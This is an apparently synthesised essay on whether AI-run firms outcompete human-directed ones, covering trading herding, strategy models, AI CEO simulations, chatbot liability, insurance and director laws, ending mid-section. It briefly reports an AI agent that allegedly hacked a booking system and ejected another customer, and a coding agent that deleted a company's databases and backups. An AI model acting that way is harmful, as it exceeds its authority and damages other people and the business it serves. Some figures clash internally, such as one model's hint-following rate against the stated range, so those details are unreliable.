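If AI managers copied one another, joint failures would become more common, but a study of trading suggests that they copy less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, published by the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat an experiment first run on 32 finance professionals. In its simplest version, traders dealt in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each got a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done. The models followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. On the rare occasions when the models ignored their hints, they traded against the crowd.

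The models behind this average differed widely. In the simplest version tested in Hansen and Lee (2026), Llama 3 followed its hints 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 37% of the time, which was less often than the professionals. All four models are also old now.

In another version of the experiment, prices adjusted slowly to new information, so following the crowd could be profitable, but the models missed some of these opportunities. At one point the asset's price was 62, but the earlier trades implied that it was worth 83 on average, even to someone with a bad hint. The AI would have sold on a bad hint because it ignored the earlier trades. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15. Owners who want profit would probably give similar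 instructions, so competition could favour AI traders that herd.

Hansen and Lee count a trader as herding only if it ignores its own information to follow others. If two copies of a model read the same news and both sell, they are not herding in this sense, but their sales still move the price. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave the risk from shared models out of their study.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined that risk in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the parts of the models' decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. More capable models were more alike in these parts of their decisions, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. In a simulated market, AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. But when every AI trader read the same false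 claim that the shares were worth 25% to 30% less than they seemed, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. An investor who doubted the claim could have bought shares cheaply, but the researchers did not test whether people would have doubted it.

Simulations of markets with only AI traders also give mixed results. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that the traders had pronounced human-like behavioural biases, and suggests that changing their instructions can stabilise the market. Hansen and Lee cite another experiment in which AI traders kept prices near the assets' true value.

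Similar opinions may matter less than similar rules for selling. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients. As the number of clients grows, the number of effectively independent investors approaches:

1 / ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)).

Here h is the share of the variation in the agents' opinions that comes from clients' personal circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remainder that is common to all AI models. H measures how concentrated clients are among AI providers and equals 1 if they all use the same one. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, clients behave like about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Even if they were spread across very many providers, the number of effectively independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

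In Kohli's simulation, however, these shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut a client's investments when prices became volatile or losses passed a limit, much as funds cut their positions in August 2007. AI agents that applied the rules every day caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much extreme selling as an automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month. Spreading clients across more AI providers made almost no difference. Varying the rules between clients, spreading sales over several days and limiting joint trading reduced extreme selling by 63% with no measurable cost to clients, and software can do all of this without a human manager.

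Firms might find it difficult to return to human judgement after a crash. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models a market in which investors lose skill as they rely on AI. Conditions that would originally have kept them from adopting a shared AI are then not enough to make them abandon it, because their own judgement has worsened. In the windfall example, a human-directed firm would therefore have to keep its people in practice through nineteen ordinary years, earning 2 less than the delegators in each.

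## An industry in which every firm lets AI choose its strategy

An AI manager can also cost its owner money by never trying a better way to do business, even if it makes no visible mistake. The agent in the Stockholm café thought its opening hours were ideal because it had sold nothing outside them. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) models an industry in which every firm hands its whole strategy to an AI that learns only from what it tries.

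### Forecasts that nothing contradicts

In the model, each firm's AI agent has a catalogue of business models, each a set of activities and the resources they need, such as a chain of discount shops with its own warehouses. The catalogue can hold trillions of entries, because it includes every business model the AI could put together from the parts it knows. In each period the agent forecasts what every entry would earn over a fixed number of periods and picks the one with the highest forecast. The firm carries it out, and the agent uses the result to correct its forecasts, but it never learns what the other entries would have earned.

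Neshenko and Ryall prove that the agents eventually reach a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each agent does what it forecasts will work best. Its forecasts are almost exactly right for the options it uses, but they may be badly wrong for the options it never uses, because it never sees results that would correct them.

Suppose a software firm can sell its program outright or rent it by subscription. Selling would earn 100 a year and subscriptions would earn 130, but the firm's AI forecasts 95 from selling and 90 from subscriptions. The firm sells and earns 100, so the AI raises its forecast for selling to 100. Every later year matches that forecast, so the firm never offers subscriptions and the AI never gets the results that would correct its low forecast for them. If the AI had instead overestimated a bad option, the firm would have tried it and lost some money, and the AI would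 have corrected its forecast.

An AI that plans ahead will sometimes try an option that looks worse, because of what it might learn. If its current strategy earns 100 a year, and it estimates that subscriptions have a 20% chance of earning 130 and would otherwise earn 80, a one-year trial costs 10 on average. Success would add 30 in each later year, an expected gain of 6 a year, so the trial is worthwhile if the AI plans at least three years ahead, including the trial year. If the AI puts the chance at 1%, the trial costs 19.5 on average and the expected gain is 0.3 a year, which would take 65 years to cover the cost. The agents in the model get stuck only after they have run every experiment that seems worthwhile to them.

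In Neshenko and Ryall's example, two firms make the same product. Each can make 22.5, 30 or 45 units, and the price falls as total output rises. At the start, each firm's agent expects to earn 837 from 22.5 units and 778 from 30, so both firms make 22.5 and each earns 1,013. Either firm could earn 1,125 by making 30 while the other stayed at 22.5, but neither tries. The firms therefore share monopoly profits without any agreement or threat, and their customers pay the monopoly price.

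If one firm tried 30 units, its rival's profit would fall to 844. The rival's agent would still expect only 778 from making 30 units itself, so it would have no reason to follow, and the firm that experimented would keep earning a third more than its rival. A human-directed firm could gain this advantage if its managers were more willing to experiment, but so could a firm whose AI was instructed to experiment.

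### What a human adds to the catalogue

The paper studies three settings. In the first, the agents start with a category for every kind of result that could occur. In the second, the market can produce a result that an agent has no category for. The agent adds the category and starts learning again, but the industry still settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. In the third, a human manager can give the AI a business model it could not have assembled itself, or a new kind of result to track.

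For example, a retailer's AI that has data on discount shops and high-quality shops could combine the two into a shop that offers good quality at a low price. It could not design a shop for one group of customers if its data did not distinguish between customers. A manager who notices that customers mean different things by "quality" and adds this to the data gives the AI new options.

A single addition of this kind can restart the search. The agent has no experience with the new entries, so it may try some of them. Rivals' agents then get results that differ from their forecasts and revise those forecasts, and the industry can settle into a different pattern. The firm that made the addition may earn more than before. In the model, rivals can react to its new business model but never add it to their own catalogues. Real rivals would copy a successful idea, so the advantage would probably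 not last as long.

Real industries may also get stuck less often than the model suggests. The proof assumes that the same combination of strategies always has the same chance of producing each result. But tastes and technology change, and an AI whose forecasts began to fail would consider alternatives. Firms run by people get stuck too. Neshenko and Ryall cite earlier research on managers who learned only from their own results and so kept investing too little in better processes. Getting stuck therefore counts against full delegation only if AI managers stay stuck longer than human ones.

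### Why managers may leave a profitable AI alone

A manager who suspects that something better exists may still not want to look for it. Neshenko and Ryall work out when a search is worthwhile. Let V be the present value of the firm's profits if nothing changes. A search costs K and succeeds with probability η. Success lowers the firm's costs by s a year, but only after the market has taken d years to settle, and disruption or retaliation may cost a further φ. The manager believes that the market will return to comfortable profits with probability ω and will otherwise become fiercely competitive. Money that arrives a year later is worth δ times as much. The search pays only if:

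η × δᵈ × (2ω − 1) × s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η × (1 − δᵈ) × V.

Suppose the present business is worth 1,000 and a search has a 50% chance of saving 10 a year. The search and the disruption together cost 30, the market takes one year to settle, δ is 0.95, and the manager is 90% sure that comfortable profits will return. The left side is then 76 and the right side 55, so the manager gains 21 by searching. If the present business were worth 2,000, the right side would be 80 and the manager would do better not to have the AI search. The manager would also do better not to search if the business were worth 1,000 but he were only 70% sure of comfortable profits returning, because the left side would fall to 38.

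The formula understates the payoff from a search by treating the firm as earning nothing while the market settles, although most firms could keep much of their old business going. But it also overstates the payoff by assuming that fierce competition would cost the firm no more than the value of the new savings, while the paper's text describes profits falling almost to zero. If profits did fall to zero, the search in the first example would lose 17 instead of gaining 21.

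Firms that can raise money cheaply have more reason to search for new business models, because they can wait longer for the gains. Neshenko and Ryall also expect newcomers to do much of the searching, since they have no comfortable profits to protect. As long as none of the established firms changes its business model, delegating to AI doesn't put any of them behind the others. A newcomer with a better idea could change that, whether the idea came from a person or another AI.

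### Whether AI can have the missing idea

Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can sense when their picture of the market is missing something and go looking for it, and that current AI cannot. They report that colleagues often object to this assumption, and they leave open whether the difference will last.

The assumption has supporters. In a debate in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Teppo Felin imagines a language model trained on every scientific text written by 1633. He argues that it would have rejected Galileo's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun, because its texts did, and could never have gone beyond what they said. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, also doubts that mining text can reveal the next breakthrough, even though text describes earlier ones. Felipe Csaszar replies to Felin that people also learn only from the past,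 and that AI can find new ideas by searching enormous numbers of combinations.

AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 support Csaszar. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had relied on it, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An AI that could only repeat the prevailing view would not have refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

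A new algorithm is still a combination of known steps, so Neshenko and Ryall could say that the AI found it inside its catalogue. But a catalogue that rich might contain almost any business idea a manager could think of. A better objection is that people had already posed the problem and a computer could check the answer, so failed attempts used only computing time, whereas someone usually has to open a new kind of shop to find out whether it makes money. Csaszar himself thinks that AI will master strategy only if people find ways to measure good strategy. In an introductory essay also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), he and his fellow editors expect AI to enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, and for now they leave framing new problems to people.

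Smelser (2026) reports in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* on a study in which AI predicted the success of new ventures better than people did. In another study, cited by Csaszar, experienced investors rated an AI's business plans above plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. AI can evidently produce unfamiliar business ideas that experts take seriously, though investors can be wrong about a plan.

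The human in the model does not need to be more creative than the AI. Neshenko and Ryall say in a note that it is enough for the person to know about different things. A second AI with different information could also meet that condition, although leading models make many of the same mistakes. An owner could also let the agent read about other industries and add entries to its own catalogue. People usually control such additions now, but an owner who delegates everything would give up that control too.

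### Trying options at random

In the equations for the third setting, a manager who keeps innovating finds new business models by chance, not by reasoning towards a better one. In each period, the manager has a fixed chance of discovering a model the AI did not know, and each unknown model is equally likely to be found. An AI could do much the same within its own catalogue by occasionally trying an unused entry at random. That could be enough, because the better option was already in the catalogue in both the software example and the two-firm example.

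The difficulty is that trying new options can be costly. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and has 1,000 untried options, one of which would earn 130 and the rest 80. If it switches the whole business to a random option each year, it loses 20 in almost every year and needs about 500 years on average to find the good one. If it has 1,000 shops and tries a different option in each, it finds the good one in a year at a total cost of about 20. This assumes that one shop's results are reliable. If they aren't, a large chain could repeat the most promising trials.

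Random trials are therefore an inexpensive substitute for human ideas when a firm can run them on a small scale. They are a poor way to choose a merger or a new factory, because the firm can seldom undo a bad choice. In decisions like these, whoever is better at judging which options are worth trying has the advantage.

Owners may also prefer their AI not to experiment. If both agents in the two-firm example tried every output often enough, both would learn that 30 units pays better, and each firm would earn 900 instead of 1,013. An owner would gain, though, if only its own agent experimented.

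### AI chief executives in simulations

In an early trial of AI in top management, the AI similarly did well but committed too heavily to what was working. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a game in which 344 students and bank executives ran a simulated car company. Hamza Mudassir, whose start-up designed the game, and three colleagues then gave the same job to OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to their account, reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs?* (2024), they compared the model with only four people, the two best students and two executives, and it did better on nearly every measure.

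But the game's virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than the students. The game included shocks like the Covid-19 pandemic, which cut demand and disrupted supplies. The best students had avoided rigid contracts, held little stock and grown cautiously, while GPT-4o had pursued rapid growth. The executives made the same mistake and were also dismissed sooner than the students, so the result is better evidence for caution than for human managers in general. GPT-4o is also long out of date.

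Later trials used more models. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, put 34 of them in charge of a simulated battery company for up to eight years. Each model had to divide a research budget between an established technology, which brought in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one that could eventually replace it. The researchers changed the names in the game so that the models could not recall published solutions. Each model's score gave equal weight to profit, revenue and final sales of the new technology.

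Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, scored above the average of 249 business students, but more advanced models from later in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below it. The newer models made high profits from the established technology but invested too little in the new one. The students had an advantage because their course had covered this kind of dilemma. Still, the newer models behaved much like the agents in Neshenko and Ryall's theory, and an owner who looked only at profits might have preferred them.

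Telling the models to concentrate on the new technology did not solve the problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but o3-mini did much worse, because it neglected the established business and ran up losses that got it dismissed early. A simple instruction from an owner can therefore do more harm than good. Since older models had balanced the established business and the new technology without such an instruction, the weakness probably came from how developers trained the newer ones, and different training might remove it.

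Starting a company from nothing was harder. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, a 500-day simulation in which an AI agent runs a software company that begins with $1 million and no customers. The agent can write programs and search the company's data, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Only three models ended with more money than they started with, though many human founders would also have lost money.

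The designers of all these games fixed the rules and payoffs in advance. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) therefore objects that the games cannot test foresight about outcomes that nobody knows yet. Real companies have given AI much less power than the games do. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund made an AI system called SKAI a voting director in October 2025, but one vote on a board is far less than full delegation.

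## Who pays when a firm's AI causes harm: Air Canada, new liability laws and insurers

An owner who lets AI run a business collects the income but may have to pay for the harm the AI does. This narrows the growth gap between that business and a human-directed rival only if the owner pays more than the rival would. Courts and legislatures have so far mostly treated a firm's AI like its staff or its website, so a given mistake costs the owner about the same whoever makes it. Insurers have gone further, and coverage under some policies may depend on whether a person took part in the decision.

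### A chatbot's promise to an airline passenger

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there wrote that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months emailing the airline. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund.

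Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) attributes those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's summary of its position.

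Rivers called the argument remarkable and rejected it. He found that Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care to keep its statements accurate, whether they came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. He also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Schneier and Sanders, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *AI and Liability*, argue that if courts excused firms for their AI's mistakes but not for their employees', owners would have a reason to replace people even with worse AI. The Air Canada ruling denied owners that advantage, but it did not make AI more expensive than staff, since a human agent who gave the same wrong answer could have cost the airline just as much.

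The award was also small. A chatbot that saves an airline C$3 per conversation still saves money overall unless more than about one conversation in 270 ends in an award like Moffatt's. Most passengers would probably not spend over a year pursuing a claim of that size.

### Two German rulings in 2026

In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm also held two managing directors responsible for false claims made by their company's chatbot. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors. A consumer organisation complained that the chatbot had falsely called the doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court ordered an end to the false claims and allowed a further appeal.

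In June 2026 another German court ruled that the AI summaries in Google's search results are Google's own content. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a notice telling users to check the answers did not protect Google. The court issued a temporary injunction against the false claims, and Google said it would appeal. A similar warning beside an AI manager's statements may give a business owner little protection.

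DLA Piper's lawyers think courts may be moving towards strict liability for chatbots' statements, under which a company pays even if it was careful. But Rivers found that Air Canada had not been careful enough, and the Hamm case was about stopping misleading advertising, so neither decision shows how a court would treat a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

All these cases concern something an AI told people. Agents that act for their owners can cause other kinds of harm, and deciding who should pay may be harder. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Blame could fall on the user, the model's maker, the company that customised the agent, or the cloud provider.

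### California's AB 316 and the European directive

California has barred the Air Canada defence by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in October 2025 that the bill, AB 316, had become law (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Krell spoke of chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, but the law's wording covers businesses of every kind.

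Under AB 316, an owner can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another party for part of it. An owner who delegated everything might argue that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, but a court could find it careless to give so much power to an agent that nobody could predict. The statute does not settle which argument should win, and an owner gains no advantage under it by having a person in charge.

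The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even without proof that they were careless. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

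A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Claimants normally have to prove the defect and its link to the damage. But a court must presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence as required. It must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can dispute either presumption. This may be harder for a company whose AI designed the product if no employee can explain the design, although good records from the AI might serve as well as an employee's testimony.

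The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. Liability falls mainly on manufacturers and importers, and in some cases on distributors and other sellers. A shop owner who buys an AI and uses it only to choose stock and set prices is not liable under the directive if the AI is defective, but could be liable under other national laws. A toy company is liable for a dangerous toy whether a person or an AI designed it. The directive could therefore make AI developers more careful without giving an advantage to owners who make their own decisions.

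### Insurers withdraw from AI, and others step in

Most businesses rely on insurance to pay large claims, and standard policies used not to mention AI. An arm of the analytics company Verisk writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it published three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them. Under the broadest, a firm's general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley goes further and offers an exclusion for any use of AI "by any person or entity".

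It is unclear how many firms have lost cover. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the Verisk exclusions immediately, but he had an interest in saying so because Testudo sells separate AI insurance. AIG, one of the insurers that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions at once, as aicentral reports in *The coverage gap*. AI exclusions were still uncommon in cyber insurance policies in December 2026, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

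Broad AI exclusions in insurance policies give owners little advantage merely for having people make the decisions. A manager who makes every decision but uses a chatbot to draft advertisements could still lose cover. Only owners who avoid AI altogether clearly stay covered, and they give up the savings from using AI.

Older policies can favour human decisions more directly, because insurers wrote them assuming that a person would make the mistake. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI that adds a false note to a patient's record. If a doctor reads the note, misses the error and misdiagnoses the patient, the doctor's malpractice insurance should pay. If the note automatically triggers a prescription, it is less clear that the policy covers the harm. Stewarts, a British law firm, likewise expects a policy for professional errors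 to require a wrongful act by the business operating the AI.

Cyber insurance has a similar gap. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of PocketOS Software in nine seconds. The most recent remaining copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that many cyber policies pay only if there was an intruder, but the company's own agent used valid credentials. The article argues that the more an owner lets AI do, the less likely an ordinary policy is to pay. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording for such cases.

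New policies are filling some of these gaps. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI risk. Where it found a public position, insurers promised cover in just over half of cases, excluded the risk in a fifth and were unclear in the rest. The paper relies mostly on insurers' public statements, so the contracts may promise less. Armilla has sold AI liability insurance since April 2025, with limits that rose to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) advertises up to $50 million in cover for AI agents that pass its audit.

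Some of this insurance would suit an owner who delegates a lot to AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the broker Founder Shield can extend a policy, for a price, to cover an AI that orders too much stock. Such cover might have been useful to the café in Stockholm. The article also mentions a property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead. A human manager would not have needed that policy, so its price slightly favors keeping a human in charge.

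### Whether insurers require human approval

If an insurer refused to pay unless a person had approved the AI's actions, the owner would have to employ someone to approve them or go without cover. There are signs of milder demands. An adviser quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* is starting to see insurers look for human involvement when firms use AI to communicate with clients. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, AIUC's audit requires a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. An owner could meet that requirement and still leave every ordinary decision, and most of the strategy, to AI.

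National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from another insurer, Cowbell, designed to cover losses from AI agents that exceed their authority or act "without required approval". Cowbell will offer it to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. The owner presumably sets the approval rules, so the policy protects owners who keep humans in charge and whose agents break those rules. An owner who requires no approvals would not need that protection, but could still be covered for inaccurate or unsafe outputs.

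Insurers could also charge more for autonomy instead of forbidding it. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that premiums should depend on what an AI may do, such as making payments or changing records, and on which approvals it needs first. An owner would then compare the discount for human approval with the cost of the staff who give it. An owner who claimed the discount but let staff approve everything unread would pay too little, unless the insurer examined the approval records. Zhu recommends making these records part of the insurance contract, but this is a proposal, and there is still little claims data for calculating the discount.

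Failures that hit many firms at once are harder to insure. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted by aicentral, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one widely used model. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this combined risk across insurers' customers, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers exclude such events. Owners who delegate to a popular AI may therefore have to bear the loss themselves if it fails across many firms. A human-directed firm that relies on the same model for daily work may have the same problem.

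*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in policies not designed for them. AIUC profits from demand for specialist cover, as Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. But if the estimate is roughly right, many owners now have insurance for their agents at no extra cost, and delegation will become more expensive as insurers notice.

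### When liability makes human direction pay

Liability gives owners of human-directed firms an advantage if owners bear the cost of the harm their firms cause, that cost is lower when people make the decisions, and the difference exceeds what delegating to AI saves.

Suppose full delegation saves a firm $200,000 a year, and a serious accident does $10 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 5% a year if AI makes the decisions and 2% if people do. An owner who must pay for all the harm expects to pay $500,000 a year with AI and $200,000 with people. Delegation adds $300,000 in liability and saves $200,000, so the human-directed owner does better by $100,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

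| Assumption | Expected liability with AI | Expected liability with people | Who does better, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays for all harm | $500,000 | $200,000 | Human-directed, by $100,000 |
| Firm has only $2 million to lose | $100,000 | $40,000 | Delegating, by $140,000 |
| Developer pays half of the harm its AI causes | $250,000 | $200,000 | Delegating, by $150,000 |
| AI's accident risk falls to 1% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Delegating, by $300,000 |

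The figures assume that owners pay whether or not they were careless. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. If courts counted human review as a reasonable precaution, an owner who used it might pay nothing after an accident, while one who did not would pay in full. This would add to the advantage that human direction gets from its safety record. But courts could accept automated tests or a second AI as sufficient care, which would remove the extra advantage.

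### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, describes the problem in the table's second row. A firm with $2 million cannot pay for $10 million of harm, so its owner has too little reason to prevent that harm and may engage in activities that cost society more than they earn. The firm also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of each premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the example, human direction does better only if the firm has more than about $6.7 million to lose.

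The experimental AI-run shops and cafés are far below that size. A large owner could also put each AI-run shop into a separate company with few assets, so that an accident at one would not endanger the others. Owners who use human managers can do the same, but they have to hire managers for every shop, while running another copy of an AI costs little.

Lawmakers can require firms to hold more capital or buy insurance. If the law required insurance and insurers refused to cover unsupervised agents, owners would have to bring people back. That is less likely now that AIUC, Armilla and others sell policies for agents. The European directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, but these schemes do not make the bankrupt firm's owner pay.

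Courts can sometimes hold the people who run a company personally responsible. The Hamm court did so with Aesthetify's two managing directors, although it ordered them only to stop the false claims. If courts also made directors pay damages personally, directors would have a strong reason to know what their company's AI was doing. That might lead them to take decisions back from the AI, or to buy better software for monitoring it.

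### Liability that moves to developers

Some proposals would make AI developers pay for more of the harm. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would give developers, who know more about their models' faults than a shop owner does, a good reason to build safer models. But an owner who no longer pays for those faults has less reason to keep people in charge. In the example, delegation becomes the better choice once developers pay for more than a fifth of the harm.

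Developers would try to recover the money from their customers. If a developer expected to pay $250,000 a year for each business that delegates fully, and charged each one that much more, the human-directed owner would again do better by $100,000. To do this, the developer would need to know which customers let the AI decide alone. If it raised the price equally for all customers, human-directed owners who use the same AI as a tool would help pay for the delegators' accidents, and delegation would keep its advantage of $150,000.

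A developer could also write contracts that make owners repay it for claims, or that forbid risky uses without human approval. Large developers might get small customers to accept such terms. This would be harder if a competitor offered the same capabilities without those terms, or if the owner could download a model and run it without such a contract.

### When keeping people in charge becomes negligent

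As AI improves, liability can become a reason against human direction. In the last row of the table, the owner who keeps people in charge pays $200,000 a year more in salaries and other costs and has twice as many accidents. After an accident, the victim's lawyer could ask why the firm had not used the cheaper and safer method. Under one traditional American test, a firm can be negligent if it did not take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the precaution is handing the decisions to AI, which would also save the firm money.

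Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau developed this argument for medicine in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). Malpractice law requires doctors to meet the accepted standard of care. If machine diagnosis becomes clearly better than a doctor's, they argue, the standard will come to require it, and hospitals will feel legal pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine. They regard this as a danger because doctors could lose the ability to check the results, and future systems would learn mostly from records earlier systems produced. They therefore propose changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

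Not all insurers treat medical AI as the safer choice yet. Newsmax reports that Armilla, which tests AI models before insuring them, avoids anything related to medical diagnosis. Its caution may reflect the size of potential claims as much as the quality of the AI.

The argument is also weaker for most business decisions than for diagnosis. Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, and can compare thousands of similar cases. A company that chooses a new market makes one decision that no one can repeat, and a bad choice mostly hurts the company's owner, who cannot sue anyone for it. Pressure to delegate is likely to come first in work such as driving, drug dosing or machine maintenance, where mistakes injure outsiders and records allow a comparison.

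An owner who keeps humans in charge could meet a duty to use AI by having managers consult it and still make the final decision. But the AI's advice would then be on record. If a manager overruled it and someone was hurt, the owner would have to explain the manager's decision, while a manager who followed bad advice could point out that the system was usually right. Managers who want to avoid blame might therefore stop overruling the AI even when they have good reasons to.

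## Laws that require a human director or reviewer

Some laws require a human to hold a post or take part in a decision, however well the AI performs, whereas liability makes an owner pay after an AI causes harm. Company law often requires human directors, some American states have passed laws about the legal status of AI, and the European Union requires human oversight of certain decisions about people. If such a law binds every competitor and the human really decides, no owner can gain an advantage by delegating that decision to AI. But many of these laws leave owners a cheaper way to comply than having a human really decide.

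### Human directors in Delaware and the United Kingdom

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board normally manages the corporation or directs its management, and every director must be a natural person, meaning a human and not a company. An AI therefore can't have a vote on a Delaware board like the one SKAI has at Kazakhstan's national wealth fund.

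British law is looser. The *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person, but other companies can fill the remaining seats. If two of those companies used software to decide their votes, they could outvote a lone human director. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) explains that Britain did not restrict companies from serving as directors before 2006. It argues against requiring every director to be human, because that would stop firms from hiring a specialist company to serve as the board. Allowing such arrangements would also make it easier to hand decisions to AI, since the specialist company could leave most of the work to it.

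A human director may not have to do much. A Delaware board can have a single member, who can approve a decision electronically without a meeting and can consent up to 60 days in advance. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. This provision does not mention software, but an employee could pass on an AI's report. One person might serve as the only director of dozens of AI-run companies and approve their plans by phone. A director who approved everything without reading it would have trouble claiming good faith, but this would matter only if someone sued.

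*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* predicts that the director's job will shrink as more decisions become computable. Owners give managers discretion because no instruction covers every case. For example, a manager who must buy materials at a fixed price can't benefit when the market price falls, and one who must always take the lowest price may end up with an unreliable supplier. If software can weigh these factors, discretion is worth less, and owners can write the software's rules into a company's charter or a contract. They can also move the computable parts of a business into separate companies.

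The paper gives the example of a tax-preparation company whose algorithm reads new tax rules and updates its own advice. At first, the directors might have human specialists check each update. Once the algorithm was better than the specialists, the directors might only need to make sure it stayed better and its software was current, just as no one checks a pocket calculator's answers by hand. The paper also cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, who thinks boards must keep some discretion to overrule an AI. Directors could keep that power and almost never use it. So far, according to the paper, no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion, because some changes are impossible to foresee.

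### State laws on AI personhood

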